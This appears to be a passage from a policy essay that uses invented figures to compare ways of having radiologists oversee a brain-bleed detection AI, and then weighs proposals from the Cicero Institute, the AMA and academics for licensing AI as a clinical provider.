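Suppose the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and 1,000 of them show a bleed. The AI is wrong on 1 percent of scans, missing 40 bleeds and raising 60 false alarms. The hospital could arrange oversight in five ways:

1. Any licensed radiologist reviews each result. She catches 67 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 0.7 percent of its correct results, as clinicians did in the experiment on knee scans.
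2. The radiologist must also pass a test on this AI. The hospital uses the test to choose and train its reviewers, which raises the hit rate to 80 percent and lowers the false override rate to 0.4 percent.
3. Specially trained technologists, who are not physicians, review each result. They catch 60 percent of the errors and dispute 2 percent of the correct results. A radiologist settles each dispute, and is right 90 percent of the time.
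4. Two radiologists with the rates from the first arrangement review each result without seeing each other's verdicts. If either disputes the AI's result, a third settles the matter, again with 90 percent accuracy.
5. The hospital lets the AI's result take effect without review, and radiologists audit 5 percent of the scans later.

These numbers are invented, except for the knee-scan rates, and nobody has shown that those rates apply to brain scans. The table shows what follows from the numbers.

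| Arrangement | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Scans physicians read | Who mainly answers for a missed bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License alone | 20 | 82 | 10,000 | The radiologist |
| License plus test | 12 | 48 | 10,000 | The radiologist, and the hospital that set the test |
| Technologists, with a radiologist for disputes | 20 | 45 | about 260 | The hospital |
| Two radiologists, with a third for disputes | 9 to 17 | 24 to 30 | about 20,200 | The radiologists jointly |
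| Authorized AI with audits | 40 | 60 | 500 | The developer and the hospital |

Relying on the license alone is simple. Hospitals already work this way, the public accepts it, and a patient who is harmed knows whom to blame. In the example, this approach halves missed bleeds, but the total number of errors stays at about 100 because the radiologists add false alarms. The hospital also doesn't know whether its own radiologists catch 67 percent of the errors or 25 percent, and it can't find out from their licenses.

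Testing radiologists on the specific AI tool they oversee measures the ability that the rule is supposed to secure, and it keeps an accountable physician in charge. It probably costs less than hiring more radiologists, and patients would presumably accept a tested physician at least as readily as an untested one. But the hospital has to repeat the test when the software changes, and a rural hospital with two radiologists may have nobody for the night shift if one of them fails. Radiologists may also resist a test whose results a patient's lawyer could demand.

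Trained reviewers without a medical license could free physicians for the hard cases. The best evidence again comes from British breast screening, where radiographers with extra training read mammograms alongside radiologists. Chen and colleagues compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers across about 1.4 million screening mammograms and found no significant difference in cancer detection rates. Both groups have to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so the radiographers get regular practice even though they have no medical license.

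Most technologists don't have that practice, and a radiologist can settle only the disputes that technologists raise. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists caught about 20 percent of the AI's errors. If technologists caught the same share, the hospital would miss about 35 bleeds instead of 20. American rules that reserve the interpretation of scans for physicians would also have to change. Some patients would object, though perhaps fewer would if they knew that the alternative was a physician who had 36 seconds for each scan.

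Second readers catch more errors than any other arrangement in the table, but how many they catch depends heavily on their independence. The hospital misses nine bleeds if the two radiologists make unrelated mistakes, but 17 if they always make the same ones. A second reader who sees the first one's verdict may simply agree with it, or assume that the first has checked properly, as each of the five lawyers in Kansas may have assumed about the others. The main objection is that physicians have to read twice as many scans.

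Breast screening also suggests a way to reduce that cost. European programs commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, led by Kristina Lång, an AI estimated each woman's risk and sent most mammograms to one reader and the riskiest to two. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers than with ordinary double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The hospital could likewise use its second reader only for scans on which the AI's confidence is low, though this won't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

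Most of the benefit in the example comes from the third radiologist. If one radiologist reviewed each result and a colleague settled only her disagreements with the AI, the hospital would miss 17 bleeds and raise 30 false alarms, the same as with two reviewers who share all their mistakes. Physicians would read only about 136 extra scans. So a hospital that can't afford a second reader might still stop a single reviewer from overruling the AI alone. In an emergency, it could treat the patient as possibly bleeding until the second opinion arrives. The colleague won't help with errors that the first reviewer misses, and 90 percent accuracy on disputed scans may be optimistic, since these are often harder to read.

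Letting the AI act alone costs the least and makes it available at any hour. One precedent is IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Its developer has accepted liability for its output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in 2018 after a trial at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87 percent of patients who had the disease and 91 percent of those who didn't, above the minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent set in advance. Utah, by contrast, set no minimum level that Doctronic's AI had to reach before moving to the next phase.

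In the brain-scan example, though, 40 patients would have a bleed that nobody looked for. The audit would come too late for most of them, and it would be poor at detecting a rise in errors. Its 500 scans would contain about five AI errors, which is compatible with a true error rate between 0.3 and 2.3 percent, so the rate could double without anyone being sure that it had. Public acceptance is also doubtful. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, and this arrangement relies on AI more heavily than that.

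This arrangement is much easier to defend when the AI has a narrower function. The FDA has cleared several tools that alert specialists to a suspected bleed and move the scan up the queue, while a radiologist still reads every scan. Nobody needs to approve each change in the queue, because a mistake means that a patient waits longer than necessary or someone looks at a normal scan too soon.

The right comparison also depends on what would happen if the AI didn't act alone. A city hospital with radiologists on duty all night would miss at least 20 more bleeds a year if it let the AI act alone. A small hospital where scans wait until morning has to weigh the AI's 40 misses against the harm from the wait.

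### Licensing the AI itself

Some reformers want states to license the AI, or the company behind it, as a health care provider. The best-known proposal is the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the model bill under which the medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's outputs. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, but neither passed. The institute published version 2.0 in August and version 2.1 on September 25. According to Nonalgorithmic, the main terms are much the same in the later version.

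Under the August text, a company that wanted its AI to diagnose bleeds without a physician would apply for a license at the highest of four levels of autonomy. It would start with a provisional license, normally for at least two years. For a full license, it would have to show that the AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty, on benchmarks that may include false positive and false negative rates. This is more direct evidence of ability than most states require of a physician who reviews an AI.

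The Cicero Institute argues that patients in rural areas wait months for specialists and people already use consumer health apps with no oversight. A licensed AI provider would have to carry malpractice insurance, report injuries and submit performance data every year. The shortage of clinicians is real, and this is a reasonable argument for regulating such services.

But the AI would treat patients before it had met the standard. The state could require physicians to confirm a set number of its diagnoses first, but wouldn't have to. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days of its completion (120 if it needed an ethics review), the company would get a temporary license by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. As precautions for an unproven system, there would be limits on where the AI could operate and how many patients it could treat, but these wouldn't apply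 to patients with a severe illness or poor access to care if a physician referred them or attested to their need.

The act also makes it hard to set limits later. A state official could adopt a general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI providers may do only with the approval of two thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six votes. The board would have four licensed health professionals, one member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. Even if all four health professionals and the public member supported a restriction, they would be one vote short. The governor would appoint the members and could remove any of them without cause.

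The institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against "professional turf wars". Stricter licensing of dentists raised prices without improving teeth, which gives that worry some support. But the rule blocks restrictions that protect patients just as effectively as it blocks those that protect professionals' incomes. The official would also need written findings, backed by substantial evidence, that the restriction was the least restrictive way to address a risk to patients, but such evidence may not exist until patients have been harmed.

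The power to stop the system is stronger. The official could suspend a license if data showed that the AI was getting worse. But the company would have to report the AI's performance only once a year, in addition to reporting particular harmful events and malfunctions. It would also have to keep a record of each version of its software for two years so that auditors could replay a decision. The requirement doesn't cover parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which in many products may be the part an auditor most needs to examine. Other licensing boards could not restrict clinicians' reliance on a licensed AI.

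The AMA rejects the idea of AI as a provider but accepts that an AI might take on clinical functions. Under its October framework, "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Nonalgorithmic. A footnote defines licensure for this purpose as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a license to practice medicine. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework covers which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

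The association has also made stricter statements. At its annual meeting this year, the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist rather than make decisions autonomously, and it opposed replacing physician review of insurance coverage with AI. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal from March, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In November, the AMA announced a policy that an AI cannot be licensed as a physician. These positions are compatible if an AI may perform a defined function within a physician's practice but may not have its own practice. It is less clear how an AI could actually perform a clinical function if it never makes decisions autonomously.

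Both proposals would let evidence decide how much the brain-scan AI may do, but they differ on who controls that permission. The Cicero act would presume that the AI may practice unless the state identified a specific risk, while the AMA would require evidence before giving it authority. The AMA's approach seems right because a missed error can kill, although its published principle doesn't specify how good the evidence must be.

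If clinical authority has to be earned through evidence, as the AMA's principle holds, then the AMA's own members should also need evidence to earn the authority to overrule an AI. A medical license alone doesn't provide it.

The Cicero Institute and the AMA both have interests at stake. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute, which presents the act as a way to attract investment. The bill would help AI companies by capping some damages and barring insurers from refusing coverage solely because an AI provided the care. The AMA's members would lose work and income to autonomous AI, as would the nurses represented by the AFT, a union that warns the act would weaken patient protections. Public Citizen, the consumer group that sided with Utah's medical board, has no comparable income to protect, but it also argues that AI must not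 practice medicine independently, because software carries none of a physician's professional duties. That objection concerns the software's standing, so a low error rate wouldn't answer it.

An academic proposal comes closer to separating the four powers. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) asks whether it is time to license AI, given that the FDA's system for medical devices has mostly dealt with tools for narrow, well-defined tasks. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, "digital boards" would handle complaints, require fixes, and suspend or revoke an AI's license. For high-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. As an AI gained autonomy, which would happen mainly in low-risk functions, liability would shift to the developer. A digital board could thus stop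 a brain-scan AI without reading any scans, while a radiologist and the hospital would still be liable for each diagnosis.

Any of these bodies could approve an AI that fails in a particular hospital. In a discussion published by Penn LDI, Bergman, who favors federal certification of autonomous clinical AI, objects to reviewing only the underlying model because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Software that finds 96 percent of bleeds on one hospital's scanners may find fewer on older machines or in patients who have had brain surgery. A national or state license would determine whether a hospital may use the AI, but the hospital would have to test it on its own scans to know how often its reviewers need to overrule it.
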